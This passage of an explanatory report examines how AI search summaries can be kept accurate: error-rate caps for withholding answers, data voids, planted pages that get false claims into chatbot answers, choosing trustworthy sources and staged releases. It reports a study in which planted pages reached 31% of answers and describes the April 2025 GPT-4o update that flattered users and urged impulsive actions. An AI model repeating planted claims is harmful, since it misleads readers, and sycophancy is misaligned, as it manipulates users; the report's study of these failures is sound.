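The guarantee is that at least 95% of random samples lead either to a cut-off whose true error rate is within the cap or to no cut-off. The scores don't need to be well calibrated, but if they rank answers poorly, the system will have to withhold most of the answers.

Because the cap limits only the average, it can let through answers that do more harm than good. Only 9% of the 1,000 answers in the earlier example are wrong, so a 10% cap would let them all through, including the 200 riskier ones that the operator should withhold. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports a case of this under a 20% cap. Loosening one model's cut-off added about 10 answers per 100 questions, and 23% of them were wrong,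 but the overall error rate stayed below 8%.

### A 1% cap in practice

If a cut-off would show 1,000 answers from the sample and three of them are wrong, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 0.77%, so the cut-off meets a 1% cap.

If the operator tried ten cut-offs, however, each had its own chance of passing by luck. The simplest correction divides the 5% risk equally among them, so each cut-off needs a 99.5% limit. The limit for the same three errors rises to about 1.09%, so the cut-off fails.

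| Errors among shown answers | Upper limit if one cut-off tried | Upper limit if ten tried |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 300 | 0.99% | 1.75% |
| 3 of 1,000 | 0.77% | 1.09% |
| 12 of 2,000 | 0.97% | 1.20% |

To certify that at most 1% of the answers shown are wrong, the operator needs about 300 marked answers, even if all of them are right. This is because a system that is wrong 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting 299 answers in a row right. Only answers that the cut-off would show count towards the 300, so if it shows a fifth of answers, the operator needs to sample about 1,500 questions.

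Many good systems also fail a test of 300 answers. A system that is wrong 0.5% of the time would get all 300 right only 22% of the time. With 2,000 marked answers, the operator can allow up to 12 errors, and the same system would pass about 79% of the time.

For low caps, the number of error-free answers needed is roughly 3 divided by the cap. In 2024, Google gave a rate of one in 7 million for policy violations, not inaccuracies. To certify a factual error rate that low, an operator would need about 21 million marked answers, all correct. Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing* counts 719,326 search quality tests in 2023, which relied on outside raters. At that pace, with one marked answer per test, 21 million would take about 29 years.

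### A correction missing from the algorithm

Dong and Shinnou's proof of their guarantee includes the correction for trying several cut-offs, but their published algorithm omits it. The algorithm tries every uncertainty score in the sample as a cut-off, possibly thousands of them, and keeps the most permissive one that passes an uncorrected limit.

If ten unsafe cut-offs each had an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be about 40% (1 − 0.95^10). *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the general formula. The real risk is lower because cut-offs tested on the same sample share most of their answers, but it can still be well above 5%.

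The paper justifies omitting the correction for multiple tests by calling its algorithm fixed-sequence testing. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) showed that an operator can skip the correction if it tests cut-offs in an order chosen in advance, usually strictest first, and stops at the first failure. But the printed algorithm keeps testing after stricter cut-offs fail, so a looser one can pass by luck.

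Adding a stop would not be enough, because the algorithm's strictest cut-off normally shows a single answer. Even if that answer is correct, the upper limit on the share of wrong answers is 95%, so the test would end immediately. An operator with a 1% cap could instead start with a cut-off that shows several hundred answers, or use a short fixed list of cut-offs and apply the correction.

The omission did little visible harm in Dong and Shinnou's experiments, where average error rates were under the cap in nearly every case. The exceptions came when a cut-off rarely passed. For one model with a 5% cap, a cut-off passed in only 14 of 100 random splits, and an average of 5.5% of the answers it showed were wrong. When most samples fail, a pass is more likely to be luck, so an operator that kept drawing new samples until one passed would have no guarantee.

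### How many answers remain

Dong and Shinnou tested seven open models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters. On TriviaQA quiz questions, Llama 3.1 8B was wrong 11.5% of the time when it answered everything. With a 5% cap, it answered 71.6% of the questions and was wrong on 4.2% of those. With a 10% cap, the seven models answered between 52% and nearly 100% of the questions.

Multiple-choice questions that required common sense gave more varied results. With a 10% cap, six models answered between 13% and 87% of them, and the seventh had no passing cut-off in 66 of 100 splits. The tests did not include a cap below 5%. At the earlier estimate of 78 million AI Overviews an hour, a 5% cap would still allow almost 4 million wrong summaries an hour.

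The upper limit also depends on the formula used. The figures above use the exact Clopper–Pearson limit. Hoeffding's formula is simpler but much more cautious when errors are rare, giving a limit of about 4.2% for three errors in 1,000. When it was used on TriviaQA with a 5% cap, no cut-off ever passed for six of the seven models.

However good the method, the system has to withhold some answers if its ordinary error rate is above the cap. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum:

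minimum share withheld = (error rate − cap) ÷ (1 − cap)

At the 9% error rate that Oumi measured for AI Overviews, an operator would have to withhold at least 8.1% of answers to meet a 1% cap. That minimum assumes every withheld answer is wrong, but real uncertainty scores are much less precise.

Newer methods can show more answers by accepting a weaker guarantee. With a 15% cap, Lin and Dong's method answered 43% to 62% of questions, compared with 35% to 55% for the exact limit. But it broke the cap in 7% to 14% of splits, because its guarantee holds only on average over many samples, and only as those samples become very large. With a 5% cap, it answered 10% to 12% of questions.

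Wang and colleagues found a case in which another recent method, LEC, gives an error rate of 20.8% under a 20% cap. Their replacement fixes this flaw, but it answered between 0.4% and 39% of TriviaQA questions under the same cap. The older Learn then Test method answered more questions than their replacement in 51 of 60 comparisons, so an operator might do best to start with Learn then Test.

### When the questions change

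About 15% of the queries Google receives each day are new to it, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Revisits 15% Unseen Queries Statistic In Context Of AI Search*. Google's John Mueller had expected AI to raise that share, but it has stayed about the same.

The guarantee can still hold when users ask new queries. A random sample of last month's traffic also contains many queries that were new at the time, so it can represent next month's traffic if the mix stays similar. If the mix changes, the error rate can exceed the cap. Suppose the cap is 1% and 0.5% of the answers a system shows are wrong. A news event then brings in a new kind of question, which accounts for a tenth of the answers shown and gets a wrong one 10% of the time. The overall error rate rises to 1.45%.

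Operators themselves also change the mix of queries that get AI answers. Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews spread from 7 countries to 229 between 2024 and 2025, and that the share of Covid queries with an AI answer rose from 1% to over 66%. A cut-off tested on the 2024 summaries would have come with no guarantee for the countries and topics that Google added.

The guarantee also holds only for the model that was tested, so the operator has to repeat the test after every model update. Web pages change without notice, and an edit can make the system's answer wrong even if the question and the model stay the same.

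Some people try to provoke mistakes. In 2024, Google reported nonsensical searches that seemed designed to produce errors. When someone shares a wrong answer, as happened with the advice to eat rocks, more people ask a question that the system is known to get wrong. An earlier random sample of searches would almost certainly have missed that question.

The effect of such changes depends on how different the new questions are. Kotte set cut-offs on one dataset to cap errors at 10% and applied them to another, where the error rate exceeded the cap in 14 of 16 cases. This was a severe test, because the models got at least 40% of the new material wrong. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) moved cut-offs between two collections of long factual answers, and error rates stayed broadly near their targets.

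A better uncertainty score can help an operator stay under a cap. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested small models that choose from a fixed list, such as the possible topics of a customer's message. When the cut-off used only the probability of the model's top choice, the smaller model broke a 10% cap in 15 of 27 tests on changed questions. A score that also considered the number of options and the gap between the top two reduced this to 5 of 27. But on two of the new datasets, even the 5% of answers in which the model was most confident were wrong 30% to 60% of the time, so no useful cut-off could have met the cap.

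### Adjusting the cut-off

An operator can grade a new sample of answers whenever it updates the model or notices a change in traffic. It can also adjust the cut-off continuously, making it stricter after errors and looser after correct answers. *PromptShift-CRC* (2026) proves that such a rule keeps the long-run average error rate close to its target, whatever inputs arrive. But a 1% average still allows every answer to be wrong on one day in 100, if traffic is equal each day and the other 99 days have no errors.

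With continuous adjustment, 14 of Kotte's 16 transfers still broke the cap at each of seven adjustment speeds. A different monitor kept all 16 within the cap, but it had the advantage of receiving marks for withheld answers as well as shown ones, and it withheld every answer when it couldn't certify that the cap would be met.

Kotte proves that if marks come only from shown answers, no rule that ever shows an answer can guarantee the cap against every possible change. The operator would then have to show readers some withheld answers to learn whether they have become safe. An operator can avoid this by having people mark a sample of the withheld answers in private.

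### Mistakes in the marking

A 1% cap requires very accurate marking. If markers miss half the errors, a system that is wrong 1.5% of the time appears wrong only 0.75% of the time. If they wrongly reject 1% of correct answers, even a flawless system will rarely pass.

Few existing checks are this accurate. The automated verdicts in Xu and colleagues' audit were wrong about 2% of the time, twice what a 1% cap allows. On TriviaQA, Dong and Shinnou counted an answer as correct if software rated it similar enough to the reference answer, so a near miss could pass. Their guarantee limits only the errors this software detects, and it may miss some.

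Experts can mark part of the sample again to estimate how many errors the ordinary markers miss. If the markers catch 80% of errors, the operator can compensate by lowering the limit on the measured error rate from 1% to 0.8%.

### Separate caps for topics and languages

A system can also meet a cap on its overall error rate while far exceeding that rate on one topic. Suppose 5% of a system's answers are about health and 8% of those are wrong, while 0.5% of its other answers are wrong. The overall error rate is about 0.9%, which is within a 1% cap.

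Separate caps would expose the problem, and the operator could set a lower cap for drug doses than for film dates. But each group needs its own marked answers. Covering 20 topics in each of the 40 languages that AI Overviews supported in 2025 would create 800 groups. At 300 error-free answers per group, the operator would need 240,000 answers. To be 95% confident that all 800 caps hold at once, it would need about 770,000, slightly more than the number of search quality tests Google ran in 2023.

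Small groups may never have enough marked answers to certify a cap. Saeed and colleagues tried to certify a 5% cap with a few hundred, and in most runs their system withheld every answer. For unfamiliar questions, they used the stricter of two cut-offs, one set on ordinary data and the other on deliberately different data. In a later analysis, they applied the stricter cut-off to every question. That approach broke the 10% cap least often, in 2 or 3 of 27 tests, but it reduced the share of changed questions the larger model answered from 60% to about 53%.

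### Sampling what readers see

The most dependable check is to keep grading a random sample of the answers readers saw. Each day's sample gives a valid limit on the share of that day's answers that were wrong, however much the questions changed, because it is drawn from those same answers, but it can't guarantee anything about the next day's.

Google already has outside raters continually assess its search results, though it describes them as judging the quality of websites, not the truth of AI summaries. It averaged about 2,000 tests a day in 2023. If raters checked that many summaries in a day, an operator could certify that day's error rate as no higher than 1% if they found at most 12 errors.

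Repeated checks create the same problem as trying many cut-offs. A 95% limit calculated every day could be too low on about 18 days a year. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) uses random samples of recent traffic to calculate limits that allow for repeated checking. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) offers a similar running guarantee that allows for gradual change, and *StreamLTT* (2026) covers streams in which questions depend on earlier ones.

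Even a sample weighted by how often people saw each answer can miss a serious shared error. At 78 million summaries an hour, a wrong answer that makes up 0.1% of showings is shown 78,000 times an hour. A daily sample of 2,000 would miss it about 14% of the time. If the sample did include it, it would probably appear only two or three times, which is well within the cap. An operator should therefore have people check the most popular answers one by one and use random samples for the rest.

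## Whose word should the system take?

A summary of web pages is usually no better than the pages themselves. If a page is a joke, a lie or years out of date, a faithful summary repeats the error and adds a link that makes it look well supported. So a system also needs a way to decide which sources to believe.

### Faithful to the page, wrong about the world

An answer is faithful if it matches its source and right if it matches the facts. A summary can be neither, as when false claims about two publishers appeared in none of the sources. Choosing reputable pages doesn't ensure faithfulness, since the audit of trending searches found almost no relationship between the quality of sources and whether they supported the claims. Checking a summary against its sources doesn't show whether the sources are true.

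The best-known faithful errors date from May 2024, just after Google launched AI Overviews in the US. One summary advised people to eat a rock a day, and another suggested adding glue to pizza sauce. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) points out that both matched pages Google had retrieved. The rock advice came from satire that may have looked like expert opinion because a geological software company had republished it. The glue suggestion came from a joke in a forum thread about getting cheese to stick to pizza.

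Google said that AI Overviews usually go wrong because they misinterpret the query, miss a nuance of language on a page, or have little good information to draw on. Before launch, it had tested the feature with deliberate attempts to provoke failures, samples of typical queries and a share of live traffic. Such tests were unlikely to include a question as rare as the one about eating rocks. Google also said that many of the circulating screenshots were fakes, including some that showed dangerous advice about smoking while pregnant and leaving dogs in cars.

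Google made more than a dozen technical changes. It limited the use of satire and humour, and of user-written content that could give misleading advice. It also restricted summaries for queries where they had proved less helpful. Google aimed these changes at broad groups of queries because fixing individual queries would not help with the next odd question. The limits on satire and forum posts address the causes of the two famous errors, but they don't help against a false page that looks serious.

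### Data voids

The rock question fell into a data void. In an ordinary list of links, a void is often visible, because the reader sees an odd mix of blogs and forums with no reputable source among them. A summary turns the same material into a confident paragraph. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, describe five kinds of void, using a classification by the researchers Golebiewski and boyd:

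- News breaks, and people search before anyone has established the facts. After a mass shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in 2017, false claims blaming left-wing groups appeared online before official information did.
- Someone invents a term, so the only pages that use it are the inventor's.
- Reliable writers stop using an old term that people still search for.
- Two phrases for one subject lead to separate sets of pages. In 2018, searches for "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" at first brought up different material.
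- A question contains a false or offensive premise that serious writers have not addressed.

The eating-rocks case is closest to the last kind, although nobody seems to have set out to deceive. People also exploit data voids deliberately. Guerra and colleagues cite research by Alyukov and colleagues, who linked chatbots' references to Kremlin-linked websites to data voids rather than to the volume of propaganda online.

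Google places warning banners on some searches with poor results, but *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) found data voids without banners. Google publishes no reports on how well the banners work, so the harm from the unmarked voids is unknown.

An AI system could withhold its summary whenever it finds too few reliable pages. This is easiest when nobody has published anything on the topic. If one person has published several professional-looking pages about it, the system has to notice that they all come from the same person.

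### Planted claims

Gizmodo reported that a BBC journalist got ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI search tools to state falsely that he had won the 2026 South Dakota International Hot Dog Championship. The stunt was harmless, but someone could use the same approach to promote a fake medicine.

Guerra and colleagues measured how often a single planted page appears in AI systems' answers. They created 56 data voids on subjects such as health, law and politics, and published one page of invented claims for each. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro short questions in neutral, excited and sceptical tones, which produced 504 answers. The planted page appeared in 31% of them, nearly always with a citation.

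Only 26.8% of the answers that repeated the invented content carried a warning, so about one in five of all answers passed on an invented claim with no sign of doubt. Asking sceptically gave little protection. The planted page appeared in 28% of answers to sceptical questions and 34% of answers to excited ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

The website's standing mattered far more. Pages on a long-established site appeared in 56% of answers, while pages on the most obscure sites appeared in none. Loaded questions about conspiracies succeeded least often, perhaps because they triggered safeguards. Claims tied to breaking news succeeded most often, which supports Google's original aim of keeping summaries away from hard news.

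The 31% does not measure the risk of an ordinary search. Guerra and colleagues tested chatbots, not AI Overviews, and the claims were newly invented, so no other page could contradict them. Every question also used the planted term or framing, as if someone had already told the user about it. But the people most likely to search for a fake supplement by name are those who have just heard about it from its seller.

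A criminal case shows how a false claim can reach AI answers without any special technique. In August 2026, US prosecutors charged an Oregon man and an accomplice with defrauding at least 26 women of about $1.3 million. Prosecutors allege that the scheme began in February 2022 and that the man met most of the women through dating apps, posing as a San Francisco 49ers player or a wealthy Swiss property investor (Fortune, 2026).

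Some of the women became suspicious and looked him up. Dupré (2026), in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*, cites a court document stating that his false social media posts led to search engines and AI having "occasionally stated" that he was a 49ers player. He then posted a screenshot of an AI Overview on Instagram as further evidence of his career. Although the headline uses the word "poisoned", the document describes ordinary lies on social media, not an attack designed for AI.

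The women had done what safety advice usually recommends, but this was a data void too. News sites have no reason to report that a particular stranger does not play for the 49ers, so the only pages about his career were his own. A system could have avoided the mistake by checking the team's roster and treating his absence from it as evidence.

In May 2026 Google extended its spam policies to cover attempts to manipulate AI answers. Offending sites can drop in the rankings or disappear from search after automated detection or human review, according to Gizmodo. This may deter companies that depend on search traffic, but it is less of a threat to a scammer who needs a false claim to last only until the victim has paid.

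### Which pages should count?

A system could accept a claim only when independent sources agree. If three pages each have a 10% chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong only 0.1% of the time. But if two of them copied the third, the chance is still 10%. This rule would have stopped the advice to eat rocks if the system had recognised that the satirical article and its reprint were one source.

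Copying can also become circular. In the 49ers case, false posts led to a false AI Overview, and the screenshot of that summary became a new post that another system could read. A system therefore has to count original sources rather than pages, by comparing wording and dates and tracing citations back to where a claim began.

On their own, language models are poor at deciding which sources to believe. In *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026), 13 open models answered questions about fictional people and places using two conflicting tables of facts, each labelled with an invented source. Eleven of the 13 preferred both government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. But when the same social media user's table appeared twice, every model favoured it over the government's. The repetition moved their preferences by about 30 percentage points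 on average, although it added no evidence.

When Schuster and colleagues instead listed two social media users as the joint source of a single table, the models still preferred the government source. This suggests that the earlier effect came from repeating the text rather than from the number of people behind it. Instructions to ignore repetition helped only partly. Giving one small model extra training and instructing it to consider credibility reduced the effect by up to 79.2%. In a search engine, removing copies before the model reads them would be safer, though reworded copies are hard to recognise.

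Requiring sources to agree would also exclude many true answers. A village library's opening hours may appear only on the library's own page, which is the best source for them.

Another rule is to discount what ordinary users write. It would have stopped the glue advice, but forum users are the experts on some questions, such as how to free a jammed part in an old vacuum cleaner or what a treatment feels like. Google limited user-written content in 2024, then announced features in May 2026 that bring first-hand views from public discussions into AI answers, according to PPC Land (2026). *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* (Budaraju, 2026) describes the aim as connecting people with "authentic voices". The two policies are compatible if the system uses forums for experience and not for safety advice, but it still has to recognise when a post is a joke.

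Attributing each claim to its source lets readers judge it for themselves. "According to his own Instagram account, he plays for the 49ers" would have been true, and a suspicious woman reading it would have learned that the claim came from the man she was checking. The attribution has to be in the sentence because so few readers open the links. Attribution can also mislead if it names the wrong source. "According to a geological software company, you should eat one rock a day" sounds more authoritative than the advice alone, so the system needs to name the satirical article where the claim began.

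A system can also report that its sources disagree. Pham Van and Tran cite a finding that 57% of web queries bring up paragraphs that contradict one another. Reporting the conflict works well for an open scientific question or conflicting release dates for a film, but it works badly for settled facts, because a single planted page could make it seem that experts disagree about whether a vaccine causes autism. The system has to say how strong the evidence is on each side, or leave out a side that has none.

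Models rarely decline to answer when sources conflict. Schuster and colleagues repeated their test with "Can't be answered" as a third option, which was correct because nothing in the tables showed which answer was right. Eight of the 13 models gave it an average probability of less than 10%. An operator who wants disagreements reported will probably have to build that into the system.

### When a page contradicts what the model learned

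A model could also disregard a page that conflicts with its training, which would have prevented the advice about rocks and glue. But the same rule would make a model reject true news. For example, if a new president were elected after the model was trained, it would still name the previous one.

Early experiments suggested that models relied too heavily on their training. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced the right answers in passages with wrong ones, and seven models ignored the altered passage about 47% of the time. By 2024, Xie and colleagues had found that larger models followed a lone document that contradicted them, but tended to keep their own answer if they had first been given evidence for it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) argues that these results are consistent after accounting for what the model was given and in what order. A search summary resembles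 the lone-document case because the model usually reads the retrieved pages before it answers.

Pham Van and Tran measured the problem on current models with a test called GRACE. Each model gets the same question several times, and only the accompanying facts change. These come from a database and may be right, missing, wrong or mixed. On questions that the models could answer correctly without help, wrong facts cut the share of right answers to 8.2% for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and 12.0% for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama gave a wrong answer in only about 20% of these cases and mostly declined to answer.

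Always trusting the page and always trusting the model both fail somewhere. Pham Van and Tran scored each method by the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With Qwen, the methods that relied on the supplied facts scored between 64 and 72 when those facts were right and between −57 and −74 when they were wrong. For any fixed rule, the overall score is a weighted average:

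overall score = share of pages that are right × score on right pages + share that are wrong × score on wrong pages

A rule that scores 70 when a page is right and −65 when it is wrong would average about 63 if 95% of pages were right, but 2.5 if only half were. Relying on memory first avoided the heavy losses, but two methods that did this scored only 40 and 1 when the supplied facts were right. Qwen's memory was also unreliable. Without any supplied facts, Qwen answered 43.4% of questions correctly and 44.6% wrongly.

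How strongly the page and the model disagree doesn't show which is wrong. One method, AdaCAD, gives the page more weight as the disagreement grows. On questions that Llama could answer by itself, AdaCAD gave a wrong answer 70% of the time when the page was wrong, compared with 20% for the ordinary model.

A better rule needs two estimates: how often pages of this kind are right, and how often the model is right on questions like this one. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time, the two make independent errors, and they now disagree. The chance that the page is right is then proportional to its reliability times the model's 20% error rate, and the chance that the model is right is proportional to 80% times the page's error rate:

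| How often such pages are right | Page is right | Model is right | Both are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (a forum post) | 23% | 62% | 15% |
| 95% (a good news site) | 79% | 17% | 4% |
| 99.5% (an official register) | 98% | 2% | under 1% |

With a 90% confidence threshold, the system should go with the register. In the other two cases neither answer is safe enough, and the system should abstain or report the conflict. The example makes both sides look a little better than they are, because models learn from the web and may have learned the same mistake that is on the page, which also makes their agreement weaker evidence.

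Pham Van and Tran built a system like this. The model writes down facts from its training in six separate attempts, a small added network estimates how reliable each statement is, and the operator sets how often the supplied facts are likely to be right. When the supplied facts were wrong, accuracy on questions the models could answer without them rose from 8.2% to 67.0% for Qwen and from 12.0% to 32.2% for Llama. When some supplied facts were right and others wrong, the system beat the best existing method by up to 26 points if it was given the true proportion.

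A search engine would have to estimate that mixture, probably topic by topic, from answers that experts have checked. The method also depends on the model's own answers being useful. On questions about housing law, where the models were wrong 60% of the time, Qwen scored 2.0 with the new system and 11.4 when it read the documents in the ordinary way.

### How Google chooses its sources

In November 2026 Google published a page of documentation, *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*, reproduces its account of how pages become sources:

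1. Google checks that its ranked search results are relevant to the query, and gives the model snippets from them.
2. The model may run related searches, which Google calls "query fan-out". For a question about a lawn full of weeds, Google gives the example of a further search for the best herbicides.
3. The model writes the answer from these results, then cites pages that support it. Google calls this "corroboration".
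4. Google chooses which links to display, balancing relevance, quality, a clear layout and a diverse set of sources.

Google also says it checks the accuracy of responses and links before showing them and continues to evaluate them afterwards, and it explains what publishers can do if it misattributes their work.

"Corroboration" in the third step means that a page supports the answer, which is less than most people would take the word to mean. A single satirical article would corroborate the advice to eat rocks. Protection against false pages therefore depends largely on the ranking systems in the first step and on the later checks. Snippets could also omit a clue from the full page, such as a label marking it as humour. The related searches bring in more evidence, but a narrow search about one part of a question can fall into a data void even when the main question doesn't.

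Publishers also influence which sources a system uses. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that websites that block Google's AI crawler are significantly less likely to be cited in AI answers than in ordinary results. If reputable newspapers block it to protect their work, the remaining pages may agree only because the best-informed sources are missing.

Google lets readers make part of this choice through Preferred Sources, where they pick the publishers they trust. In May 2026 it extended the feature to AI Overviews and AI Mode, where those publishers carry a "Preferred" label, according to Android Central's *Google is giving a big credibility upgrade to AI overviews in Search*. Google also expanded its "Highly Cited" labels, which mark original reporting that other outlets often refer to. These labels could help readers find where a story began, but other outlets can cite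 a report without confirming it.

Google reports that people are twice as likely to click on a preferred source as on an ordinary link. The feature probably has little effect on errors, because the labels marking preferred sources seem to appear only when a reader hovers over the sources or looks at the link panel. Readers can also choose an unreliable site they trust, so the feature suits personal taste in news better than questions with one right answer.

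### Deferring to official bodies

The simplest way for a system to resist manipulation is to trust the organisation responsible for the fact, such as the football team for its roster or the medicines regulator for an approved dose. A swindler can open a social media account in minutes but can't easily edit a government website. The system also doesn't have to judge how convincing a page sounds, which a skilled liar can control.

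The system has to confirm that a page really belongs to the organisation it names. Schuster and colleagues found that models preferred claims with any named source to claims with none, and favoured newspapers with a larger stated circulation and accounts with more followers. The labels were all fictional, so a model may accept a page headed "health ministry" without checking its address.

An official page can also be out of date. Suppose a regulator lowers the maximum dose of a drug but leaves the old leaflet online, and a hundred pharmacies have copied it. The old dose now appears on an official page and on a large majority of the others. Preferring the newest page would fix this case, but people who exploit data voids rely on that preference. It is safer to compare dates only among pages from the same official body, and to state the date in the answer.

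Sometimes the authority is mistaken. In March 2020 the World Health Organization told the public that Covid-19 was not airborne, but it later accepted that the virus spreads through the air. A system that always deferred to the organisation would have given everyone the same wrong answer in the meantime. By July 2020 more than 200 scientists had publicly challenged the organisation's position, so a system could have given the official view and also reported that it was seriously disputed.

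Schuster and colleagues think trust in institutions is generally good, but they warn that lobbyists can capture institutions and that official views can drown out marginalised people who know more about their own situation. Governments also spread propaganda, so a system that generally prefers government sources would favour some deliberate falsehoods. Nor should a system rely only on an agency's own account of its failures. If residents report that a regulator ignored a chemical leak, the regulator's denial should not settle the matter.

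Departing from official sources still takes very good judgement, because most challenges to them are wrong. Suppose some page contradicts an official body on each of 1,000 questions, and the official body is wrong on 20. A system that always defers to the official body gets 20 wrong. A second system recognises 15 of the 20 official errors but also believes 5% of the 980 false challenges, so it gets 5 + 49 = 54 wrong. To beat the first system, it would have to believe fewer than about 1.5% of the false challenges. Guerra and colleagues planted pages that got into 31% of answers. This suggests that today's systems are far from that accurate, although no official page contradicted the planted ones.

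The case for reporting a challenge is stronger when it comes from a source that is hard to imitate, such as another country's regulator or researchers with published studies. Limiting exceptions to such sources would keep out most planted pages and still let a summary report a dispute like the one over Covid-19. It would not help a lone expert whose findings nobody has yet confirmed. In the early 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren linked stomach ulcers to a bacterium, against standard medical teaching, and received the Nobel Prize for it in 2005. A cautious summary would have left out their work at first, and readers could have found it only in the links below the summary.

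## How should a change be released?

Even a system that abstains well and chooses good sources can suddenly get worse if its operator changes the model, its instructions or the kinds of queries it answers. A staged rollout limits the damage by releasing a change to a growing share of users while the operator watches for faults. If the operator finds one, a rollback returns all users to the previous version.

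### The stages of a release

| Stage | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Errors on questions prepared in advance | Errors nobody thought to test for |
| Running the new version unseen | Worse answers to real queries | How people react to the answers |
| A small share of live traffic | Common faults, and how people react | Rare faults |
| Stepwise growth | Rarer faults, and problems under heavy traffic | Effects that take months to appear |
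| A group kept on the old version | Slow effects, and whether the release caused them | Faults that both versions share |
| Rollback | Whether the fault disappears with the new version | Which part of the change was to blame |

In offline tests, developers give the new version prepared questions before any user sees it. This is the safest way to try questions about drug doses or poisons. In 2025 OpenAI tested new versions of ChatGPT's models on maths, coding, conversation and safety, and experienced staff talked to each one to form their own impressions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

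Next, the operator can run the new version on real queries while still showing users the old version's answers. Users don't see the new version's mistakes, so the size of the test is limited only by the resources needed to process each query twice.

Testing both versions on the same queries also makes comparisons more precise. Suppose a change raises the error rate from 9% to 10%. If the two versions answer different queries, experts need to mark about 13,500 answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise with a standard significance test. If both versions answer the same queries, and the new one changes 2% of the answers from right to wrong and 1% from wrong to right, about 2,350 queries are enough. The experts can also skip every query on which the two answers agree.

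A chatbot's operator can do something similar by having the new model write the next reply in stored conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) used simulations to predict how often GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 would misbehave in various ways after release. The predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But if some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, a forecast that nothing will change would also correlate well.

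The simulation was more accurate than that forecast for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rate changed less. The method therefore seems most useful for spotting large changes. Stored conversations also contain people's replies to an older model, and those people might have replied differently to the new one. This matters less in search, where most queries don't respond to an earlier answer.

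Then the operator gives the new version to a small random share of users, perhaps 1%, and compares them with users of the old one. Companies call this an A/B test. The sample should cover every country, language and type of device that the release will reach. If the first 1% all search in English, the operator will miss faults that occur only in Hindi.

If nothing goes wrong, the operator raises the share of users who get the change in steps, such as 5%, 25% and 100%. Before the first step, it should write down which results will pause or reverse the release. Otherwise, staff who have spent months on a change may find reasons to overlook a bad result. Each step also has to last long enough for the evidence to arrive.

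Keeping perhaps 1% of users on the old version for a few months after a release lets the operator measure effects that build up slowly. It also keeps the old version ready to run, which makes a rollback quicker. If no earlier version was good enough, the operator has to turn the feature off, as Apple did with its AI summaries of news notifications.

### What a small release can reveal

Suppose a system answers 100 million queries a day and a fault spoils one answer in 100,000. A full release produces 1,000 wrong answers a day, and a release to 1% of users produces 10. If one viewer in 1,000 reports the fault, the operator can expect one report a day at full release and one every 100 days at 1%. More common faults produce reports much sooner:

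| Share of answers with the fault | Wrong answers a day, full release | Wrong answers a day, 1% release | Reports a day, full release | Reports a day, 1% release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 0.01 |

If an operator releases a change to 1% of users for a week, there is only about a 7% chance that anyone will report the rarest fault in that time. Most operators would have moved on to the next step by the end of that week.

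If the operator relies on reports to find a fault, an average of 1,000 people will see it before the first report, whatever the size of the release, because only one viewer in 1,000 reports it. A small release limits how many more people see the fault after that report. If the operator takes two days to act, about 2,000 more people see it in a full release and about 20 in a 1% release.

The operator also has to distinguish reports of a new fault from ordinary complaints. If 1% of answers are already wrong for other reasons, people in the 1% release send about 10 reports a day, give or take three. A new fault in one answer in 100 doubles that number, which the operator should notice within a day or so. A fault in one answer in 1,000 adds only one report a day, so the total would take about 40 days to rise clearly above normal variation.

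Small releases catch common faults, but finding rare ones takes a more active search. A random sample of 2,000 answers has only a 2% chance of including a fault that affects one answer in 100,000. However, rare faults often belong to one type of query. If all the faulty answers come from a type that makes up one query in 1,000, then 1% of the answers to that type are wrong, and a sample of 300 of them has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong answer.

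The operator has to guess which type to test, and the change is usually the best clue. For example, a release that adds ten languages should be tested in those languages.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a way to estimate rare failures before they happen. For each test query, they estimate the probability that the model will give a particular kind of bad reply. The highest probability they find grows predictably as they try more queries, so they can extrapolate to many more queries than they tested. Their forecasts worked for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. At that ratio, an operator would need to test about 100,000 queries to forecast one day of 100 million.

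Jones and colleagues studied behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry and seeking power, so the method may work less well for ordinary factual errors. It also requires someone to define the bad behaviour in advance.

### The update that flattered ChatGPT's users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, to make its personality feel more intuitive. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with them too readily, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI recognised this behaviour as a possible risk to mental health. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

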